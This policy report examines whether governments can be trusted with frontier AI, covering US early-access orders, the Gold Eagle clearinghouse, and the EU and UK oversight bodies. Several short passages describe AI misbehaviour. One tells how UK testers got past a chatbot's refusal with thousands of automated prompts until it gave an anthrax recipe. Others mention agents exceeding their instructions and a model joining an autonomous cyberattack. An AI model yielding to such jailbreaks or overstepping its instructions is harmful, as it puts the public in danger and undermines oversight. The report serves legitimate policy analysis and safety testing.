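# Can governments be trusted with frontier AI? Governance capacity and the state's own use of AI

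## What does it mean to trust a government with frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. Governments write rules for the companies that make these systems, and they also use the systems themselves for intelligence analysis, military planning and a good deal of ordinary office work. Trusting a government with frontier AI means relying on it to keep private firms from doing serious harm and to keep its own police, soldiers and spies within the law when they use the same tools.

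In 2026 the United States filled both roles with one family of models. In April the AI company Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview to about 50 partners but kept it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for Congress. That month the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, was examining the model's hacking skills, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service, was already using the model.

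In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, and the company switched both off for every customer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* includes a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote two weeks later, saying "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 back. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), before the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that a supply contract with the agency was in its final stages.

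So one government tested a model for danger, arranged to buy it for its intelligence service and decided who else could have it. Each decision may have been sensible, but an outsider can't tell from the decisions alone whether to rely on that government. They are evidence that it has power and perhaps skill, but not that it will use them with restraint.

### Capacity, accountability and access

Political scientists call a government's ability to achieve its policy goals *state capacity*. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, uses the term this way and sees its decline in laws that Congress passes but agencies fail to carry out. *Governance capacity*, applied to AI, is the ability to make rules for the technology, carry them out and correct failures, both in the government's own use of AI and in the market. *Regulatory capacity* is the part of governance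 capacity that concerns private firms, namely the staff, powers and information a government needs to check and correct them.

A tax authority that collects nearly everything people owe with the help of a scoring model has high state capacity. Its governance capacity is still low if nobody there can find out why the model flagged a given taxpayer, or fix the model when it flags the wrong ones.

*Accountability*, unlike capacity, is a duty. Officials are accountable when they must disclose and justify what they do to a body that can impose consequences on them. A minister who explains himself to a committee with no power over him is not accountable to it. Secrecy makes accountability harder but does not necessarily end it, since a court or legislative committee can review classified work. The people affected by a decision, however, cannot examine it themselves. Under the White House's *Promoting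 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models warrant early government review. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, complained that the decision rests on a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

*Full access* means use of a frontier model without the limits, monitoring or outside review that apply to other users. News reports use the phrase more loosely, often to mean only that an agency can now log in. Even in the stricter sense, access comes in degrees. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that CAISI frequently receives models with the safety guardrails stripped back, but for testing. The NSA contract that The Decoder describes bars the model from processing Americans' data, so on paper it falls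 short of full access. Even if a contract keeps every limit in place, the supplier may be unable to monitor an agency that runs the model inside its own classified network.

### The older problem

James Madison described the underlying difficulty in 1788 in *Federalist* No. 51, an essay defending the proposed American constitution. When people govern other people, he argued, "you must first enable the government to control the governed", and then oblige it to control itself. He saw elections as the main control on government but didn't think they were enough, so he also wanted "auxiliary precautions" in the form of separate branches of government, each with the means and the personal motive to resist the others. His remedy assumes that officials are ambitious, not that they are good, and uses the ambition of some to check that of others.

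The economist and political scientist Barry Weingast gave the problem its best-known modern form in 1995, in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*. He observed that a state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Writing limits into a constitution doesn't solve this, because the state itself enforces the constitution. Weingast concluded that limits have to be self-enforcing, meaning that keeping them must be in officials' own interest. He looked for examples in certain kinds of federalism, where a region that abuses its businesses loses them to its neighbours.

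Weingast's dilemma applies to frontier AI almost unchanged. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the NSA has been using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Both jobs use the same skill, so a government that can tell whether a model is able to break into a network has most of what it needs to break into networks, whoever they belong to.

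The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of power that people conflate when they call a state "strong". *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984) defines *despotic power* as the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society, and *infrastructural power* as the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do what he liked to any subject, but he lacked the officials and information to do much about most of them. A modern democracy has much weaker despotic power, but enough infrastructural power to tax wages before workers receive them.

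Infrastructural power used to be slow to build. It took trained clerks, registers, roads and a literate population, and the people who did the work could refuse, leak or stall. A government can now buy a frontier model that does some of the clerks' reading and sorting. This is a reason to think AI may raise infrastructural power faster than anything else about a state changes, including its ability to notice when the new systems go wrong.

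Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) draws the last distinction, between how well a government performs and whether it is democratically accountable. It defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. Many scholars believe that accountable governments also perform better. Fukuyama thought this might be true, but he deliberately left accountability out of the definition because including it would make the belief impossible to test. Because an authoritarian state can be well run and a democracy badly run, anyone assessing a state has to look at both its performance and its accountability.

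### Three failures and four kinds of government

A government with a frontier model can fail in three ways. The first is *error*, where officials use the tool in good faith and get a wrong result, such as a false match or a misread message. The second is *loss of control over the tool*, which covers theft, leaks, AI agents that go beyond their instructions and, in a milder form, dependence on someone else who can switch the tool off. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June export-control dispute because of a decision made outside the agency. The third is *deliberate abuse*, where the tool works and officials use it for unlawful or illegitimate ends.

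The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard against one failure may do nothing about another. In early 2026, Anthropic asked the Pentagon for two exceptions to its use of the company's Claude models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans because it violates fundamental rights. Better models would weaken the first argument, which is about error, but strengthen the second, which is about abuse.

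Crossing capacity with accountability gives a rough map of where each failure belongs.

| | High accountability | Low accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **High capacity** | Occasional error, which outsiders can find and force the agency to correct | Deliberate abuse, competently done, with errors hidden |
| **Low capacity** | Frequent error and loss of control, which outsiders find but the agency struggles to repair | All three failures together, with nobody placed to sort them out |

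Suppose a police force uses a model to search seized phones. If the force has high capacity and high accountability, the model sometimes mistakes a joke for a threat, but a defence lawyer obtains the logs, a judge throws out the evidence and the force corrects the system. If the force is just as accountable but has low capacity, the judge still throws out the evidence, but the force can't work out how many earlier cases had the same fault. It may also have left copies of the phones' data on a contractor's poorly protected server.

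Without the judge, and without the lawyer's right to the logs, a highly capable force can search journalists' phones for their sources whenever a minister asks, and it will find the sources. An unaccountable force that is also incompetent responds to the same request by identifying the wrong people, arresting them and losing the files to a criminal gang. Its incompetence gives some protection against abuse, since the real sources may go free, but the protection is poor and a better AI model would remove it.

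The map's obvious weakness is that its axes interact. Pahlka's essay is mostly about one such interaction, in which checks meant to make agencies careful leave them less able to do the work. Her clearest example is a federal information security law that offers some 300 controls, from which a competent team is supposed to choose the relevant ones. In practice teams have to implement all of them, because the people who sign off mostly lack the expertise to judge which controls matter and will be held responsible for an omission but not for a delay. This adds months or years of work and, she argues, makes security worse, because completing the checklist uses up the time for testing. She expects the same thing to happen to AI safeguards and concludes that responsible use will depend on competence far more than on rules.

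This is a good argument about civilian agencies, though it rests on revealing cases rather than a systematic comparison, and Pahlka accepts that constraints are necessary. It also assumes that agencies drift towards caution, which not all of them do. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. An office that processes benefit claims may need permission to use its judgement, but competence alone won't fix the different problem of an intelligence service that has a secret budget and is eager for new tools.

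Pahlka's example shows that in both cases the overseer needs capacity too. A reviewer who can't tell a relevant safeguard from an irrelevant one will either demand every safeguard or approve everything, and neither response restrains anybody.

### Regulating firms and restraining oneself

A government that tests models well and catches careless developers will not necessarily handle those models carefully itself, because it has different incentives and powers when it oversees its own use. An inspector who finds a fault in a company's model has done the job well, but an official who finds the same fault in the ministry's own system has delayed a programme, embarrassed a minister and perhaps created evidence for a lawsuit. Fines and bans on sale are also aimed at companies, and when a state fines its own agency, the money stays within the government.

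American practice in late 2026 illustrates the asymmetry. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the White House and six technology companies set dates for carrying out an accord on AI safety. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. All the milestones in the announcement concern the companies. Kosiba promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's own use of AI complied with the law, but this leaves the NSA to check itself.

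The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA, which also answers to an inspector general, the intelligence committees of Congress and, for some of its surveillance, a special court. But any restraint those bodies impose comes from their independence and legal powers, not from how well CAISI tests a model for Microsoft.

A government that can't evaluate a company's model is unlikely to evaluate its own deployment well, so weak regulatory capacity is a bad sign for the state as both regulator and user of AI. Strong capacity makes errors in the state's own use less likely and helps officials understand how to keep control of the model. But it doesn't indicate whether they will abuse the model, and it may even help them do so, since knowing where safeguards fail makes them easier to bypass.

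### Which body, which tool, which use

The political theorist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), treated trust as a three-part relation in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. The question "Do you trust the government?" leaves out what the government is trusted to do and is vague about which part of government is meant. People have no alternative to relying on their security services, but this reliance is well-founded trust only when evidence about a particular body, tool and use justifies it.

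In the Mythos case, "the government" was several bodies acting at odds with one another. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used the company's model. In April, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian body that helps protect banks and power plants, had no access to the model, according to *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). It got access in June but was still waiting for clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Spy agencies and the Commerce Department also disagreed over which of them should test models, according to a Washington Post account cited in *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026).

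The courts also split over the Pentagon's two risk designations. The Congressional Research Service records that a federal judge in California struck down one in August and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. Those rulings are accountability in the full sense because they carry consequences. They happened because a company with billions in revenue knew what the government had done to it and could afford to sue. A person whose messages pass through a classified system usually won't know about it and so can't challenge it in court.

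Trust in an agency should be specific to the model and the use. Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos 5 partly lacks, so an agency's good record with Fable is weak evidence that it should have Mythos. Frontier models also change, so a good record with this year's model is weaker evidence about next year's. An agency might deserve full confidence when it searches its own networks for flaws but very little when it searches citizens' records. Uses with irreversible mistakes, such as missile strikes, require more evidence than uses with correctable ones, such as benefits letters.

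Useful evidence would include logs that outsiders can inspect, the number of staff who understand the system, and a history of mistakes the agency found and fixed. Some of this evidence is getting harder to obtain. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models.

When the public can't see the evidence, it has to rely on overseers who can, and those overseers need scrutiny too. In June, Senator Mark Warner said in a hearing that, according to the NSA's chief, Mythos had broken into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) also reports that an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could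 exploit them in that time. The two accounts have very different implications for how safely the state could hold such a tool, and the public could not check either.

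## What access do governments have to frontier AI, and who decides?

How much an outsider can check depends partly on how the government accesses a model. A supplier can monitor and close the account of a clerk with a web subscription, but it may see nothing of what an analyst does on a sealed intelligence network, even if both use nearly the same software.

### Six routes to a model

The simplest way for a government to get access is through a commercial subscription. Officials get the same model and safeguards as any business customer, and use it to draft, translate, summarise or write code. The model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can log requests, refuse some of them and close the account. Its *usage policy*, which sets out what customers may do with the model, applies to a ministry as it does to any other customer. Courts, auditors and people who file freedom-of-information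 requests depend on the agency's own records, and an official who pastes a case file into a personal account may leave the agency with no record of it.

An authorised government version is much the same model running in a cloud service that the state has cleared for official data. In the United States, FedRAMP, a federal programme that vets the security of cloud services, gives this clearance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for federal work this way in August 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous cyberattack. Such an incident need not block clearance, because FedRAMP examines whether a service protects the data that agencies put into it, not what an agency then does with the answers. The supplier can usually still enforce its policy on this route, though a contract may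 restrict which of its staff can read government data. Inspectors general and legislative auditors at least have a documented system to start from.

In a classified deployment, the model runs on a network built for secret information, which American law calls a national security system. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists the uses of these systems as intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons. Officials can give the model intercepted messages or war plans. The supplier can check whether the agency is complying with its contract only if the agency gives the supplier's cleared staff access, and it can withhold the next version more easily than it can stop the current one. Outside review falls to the few judges, inspectors and legislators with clearance.

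Suppliers give some customers a version without some of the refusals built into the public product. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The difference matters most in hacking. Mythos Preview found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An agency with the less restricted version can get help with some requests that the public version would refuse. A supplier that hosts the model still sees the requests and can withdraw the model. An outside reviewer first has to learn which version the agency has, and a purchase record may not show that.

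Early access lets officials use a model before it goes on sale, usually to test it. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examine unreleased models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. AI Law Wiki (2026) dates similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to 5 May 2026. The supplier sets the terms and can end the arrangement. CAISI reportedly stopped publishing its findings just as more companies joined, which made early access harder for the public to check. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* describes the halt as a pause while agencies carried out the June executive order.

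The last route is to use an open-weight model, which needs nobody's permission. Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Any government can download them, run the model offline and train away its refusals, and the developer can't see or reverse this. Only the state's own laws and institutions can restrain how it uses the model. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but they give even badly governed states a minimum level of capability that no supplier can withhold.

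### The order of 2 June 2026

Mythos led the US government to make early access a national security procedure. In May, President Donald Trump abandoned a draft order that would have given the government 90 days with each new model, Tom's Hardware reports, and an earlier unsigned draft would have made vetting compulsory. Under Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, the access period is shorter and companies' participation is voluntary.

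Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director then decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens or at sorting citizens by political opinion would not qualify on that basis.

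A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", a phrase which implies that the government is also a trusted partner. That period ends with the release to partners, which may come before the public release, so officials could have the model for considerably longer than a month before the public does.

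The section doesn't limit officials to testing the model during those 30 days. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but the order leaves their content to a later framework. Most of these requirements protect the developer's property from the government rather than the public from what the government might do with the model.

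Developers and officials then choose the remaining trusted partners together, though the order doesn't define "trusted". The stated aims are "secure innovation" and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. A separate clause tells CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It makes sense to help these groups, because criminals attack them and they have few specialists. But with so few specialists, some of them would struggle to keep such a model safe, and the order includes no test of whether they can.

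Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that the government has no veto and that developers control the timing of release. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement without statutory authority, and the order invokes none.

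Companies may still find it hard to stay out. The order has no penalty for refusing, but a company that refuses may do worse in government contracts or miss selection as a trusted partner, according to lawyers at Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company left off a partner list would have to find another law to sue under.

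### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. Models like Mythos find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organisations may waste effort scanning the same code. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, rank them and get patches to the people who need them.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security run it jointly. It was already receiving reports of flaws on launch day, according to MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says*. Officials declined to name the companies taking part, according to CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for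 cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order them, and that the administration had not said which agency would manage it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

Protecting this data is important because a list of confirmed, unpatched flaws is very useful to an attacker. The agencies that the Treasury had to consult when it set up the clearinghouse include the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as part of its job. The order contains no rule on whether an agency may exploit a flaw before the fix goes out. These accounts contain no evidence that any agency has done so, but the order doesn't name an outside reviewer who could find out.

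### A framework the public can't read

A White House official told Semafor that the framework for early access was ready by its 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August but did not let them photograph or scan it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials had no plans to publish it. A month later, the companies were working largely from memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026).

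Outsiders therefore know only what unnamed people who attended have told them. Several attendees told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without specifying what counts as either. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, only some employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

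The logs are the best safeguard in this account, because a complete log might show whether an official had used an unreleased model to break into a system unrelated to the review. But logs restrain people only if someone independent reads them, and the sources don't say who would. The sources also told Axios in September that companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review the models, and that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release.

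The order relies on a measured capability, but the framework's reported definition oddly adds a condition about how the developer distributes the model. An open-weight model that hacked as well as Mythos would apparently escape review, even though nobody could withdraw it after release. The government could download the model then, but attackers would have it too.

There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. Publishing the tests would reveal to foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. But the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process. It neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. It is hard to see how an adversary would gain from learning which office reviews a model or what makes a partner trustworthy.

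Secrecy also affects competition. Smaller laboratories worry that it gives a head start to companies that have seen the rules, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders don't know the evaluation criteria, who the trusted partners are, or even which companies the White House invited.

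The early-access framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covered. The framework is separate from two later documents, a further executive order and the accord with AI companies, which the White House announced on 29 September, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The December milestones that CNA described belong to the accord, not to the framework.

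Congress is now the most likely source of outside scrutiny. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January those chairs will be able to subpoena the framework, but they may not get it, and the public may not see it even if they do.

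### Who was choosing the partners in July?

The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes that statement and a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. It also cites an Axios report that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the partners as entities that the federal government had vetted, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

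On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Each company had itself chosen the members of its early-user programme, Project Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI, but CNBC's sources said both lists now needed government approval. The White House responded that participation was "voluntary", in line with the order's disclaimer that it creates no approval requirement for releases.

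The report and the denial can both be true. A company gives the government some control by telling it who is on a list, more by letting it vet the list, and more still by waiting for its permission to launch, and it can do all three without a legal duty. Its cooperation is voluntary in practice only if it can refuse without suffering for it. OpenAI accepted its restriction two weeks after the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models, and the Center for American Progress reads those controls as an implicit threat to every developer. The centre is a left-leaning critic of Trump, and its inference about OpenAI's motives goes further than the company's own statement. Still, the word "voluntary" won't be convincing until a company declines such a request and launches unharmed, and these accounts don't describe one that has.

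Constantin also says the government chooses partners through Gold Eagle, which is hard to reconcile with the order, since it gives the clearinghouse no role in that choice. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats the access framework as a separate process that Gold Eagle doesn't alter. If CNBC's sources were right, officials were approving partner lists in July through a body set up for another purpose, about two weeks before they finished the rules for approving them.

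Officials have a reasonable claim to some say in who gets access. They may know better than a software company which power grids and banks an enemy would attack first, and a company choosing alone has an incentive to favour good customers. But an administration could favour its friends. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warned in a comment cited by Tom's Hardware that the order could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines a White House that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. No published rule would prevent this, and if the list of partners stayed secret, the excluded party might never know.

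### Other governments

Foreign governments' access depends on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco, and little about that access is public. The clearest refusal was the June ban on foreign nationals, which, as written, applied equally to British and North Korean security officials. The ban was brief, but it showed allies that they could lose access through no fault of their own.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with leading developers. Levi and colleagues consider this a more institutionalised government role than the American framework. The agreements let specialists find out what a model can do, but they don't entitle British police or intelligence officers to use it in their work. Developers can also withdraw, because the agreements are voluntary.

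The European Union relies on law instead. Under its AI Act, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to regulators, as Axios notes, and face large penalties for breaking the rules. But these reports come after something has gone wrong, and they don't help a government that wants to use a restricted model to find holes in its own networks first. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, Conner still had no public answer on whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

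China's position is different because it has its own developers. The Center for American Progress counts DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the companies building frontier models. A state with domestic developers can negotiate with them or pass laws that bind them, whatever the US government decides. Most governments have neither such companies nor a testing institute that developers want to work with, so they can use only commercial products and open-weight models.

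None of these decisions appears to have depended on how well a government would supervise its own use. The export controls distinguished between people by nationality, and British testers have access for the narrower purpose of evaluation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published criteria for judging a customer government's governance capacity, and the American order has none for trusted partners, foreign or domestic. The closest it comes is requiring the American government itself to meet conditions on cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality during early access. Those conditions address theft and leaks, so an agency could meet them all and still be unable to detect a wrongful search or unwilling to stop one.

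## Do regulators have the people, powers and information to check frontier AI?

A government that wants to check a frontier model must learn that the model exists, get access to it, test it, decide what to do about it and enforce that decision. These steps need different resources.

| Step | Staff | Computing power | Legal authority | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learn that a model exists** | People who follow the industry and handle tips | Very little | A duty on developers to report models and incidents | Only for tips from intelligence agencies |
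| **Obtain access** | Engineers and lawyers who know what to ask for | Secure machines, if the model leaves the developer's servers | A right to demand the model as well as documents about it | Needed if the government classifies the tests |
| **Test it** | Specialists in hacking, biology, chemistry and AI agents | Enough for thousands of automated attempts on an isolated network | Freedom to choose the tests and publish the results | Needed for much of the work on weapons |
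| **Reach a decision** | Officials who can interpret the results | Very little | A set threshold and a named decision-maker | Needed if the evidence is secret |
| **Enforce it** | Investigators and litigators | Some, to check that a fix works | Power to fine, restrict or recall | Needed to defend secret evidence in court |

The first step, knowing that a model exists, is harder than it looks because a developer can use a model internally before anyone outside the company has heard of it. Money helps most with testing, but only a legislature can grant a right of access or a power to fine. A body can therefore be very good at one step and unable to carry out the next.

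### The AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of Heise's reporting by the German trade site etailment.

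The office sent its first requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks. The office had identified these companies, which is modest evidence that it can manage the first step of oversight.

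It is unclear whether companies had to reply to the office's requests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules Mondaq describes for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it answers falsely. If the same rule covers models, companies could decline to answer the office's first questions. The Act does, however, let the office go further and evaluate a model itself when a developer's information isn't enough.

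Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and stresses that the requests are not findings of wrongdoing. No fine or order against a model developer appears to have followed by early December. Four months is too short to conclude that the office is timid, and the Commission does punish large technology companies under other laws. In July it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

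Testing is further behind. In September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to examine the most advanced models, and it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It can consult a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can tell the office which tests to run, but the office also needs people to run them on every new model. Accounts of its first months of enforcement don't give its headcount or budget, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it has them.

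National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems. Verdict says member states are supposed to designate these authorities and give them enough resources, but neither it nor Help Net Security reports how many of the 27 have done so. A count of designations would show little about their resources, because a government can name an existing regulator without hiring anybody. The EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027, which gives slow governments more time. But the Act's bans and its labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes already apply, and a country without a working authority can't do its share of enforcing them.

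### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute has hardly any legal powers, but it does have the testers that the AI Office is still looking for. It employs roughly 100 people from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile reprinted in The Indian Express. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

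Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. Its testers try to make models do what developers have trained them to refuse. In one session that the New York Times watched, four testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The testers have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested, and they share the results with the companies, which try to fix the gaps. The institute published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

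All of this depends on the companies' consent. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Access then improved a good deal. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had received Mythos and Fable before release. But on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to any organisation outside the United States.

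Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The Trump administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

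The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

The Commons business committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal right to access models or power to halt unsafe development, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply evidence and the regulator would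 enforce. In August, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a legal duty to submit models for testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

The division of labour is sensible, because developers may show more to a laboratory that can't fine them. The institute also needs more scrutiny than it gets. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to its director in September that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. When an MP asked which developers grant early access, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute tests. Without a list of those developers, Parliament can't easily tell which companies are withholding access.

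### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by mid-October, does similar work with much less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total nearer $15 million by adding this year's half of a loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, which implies that CAISI has around 30.

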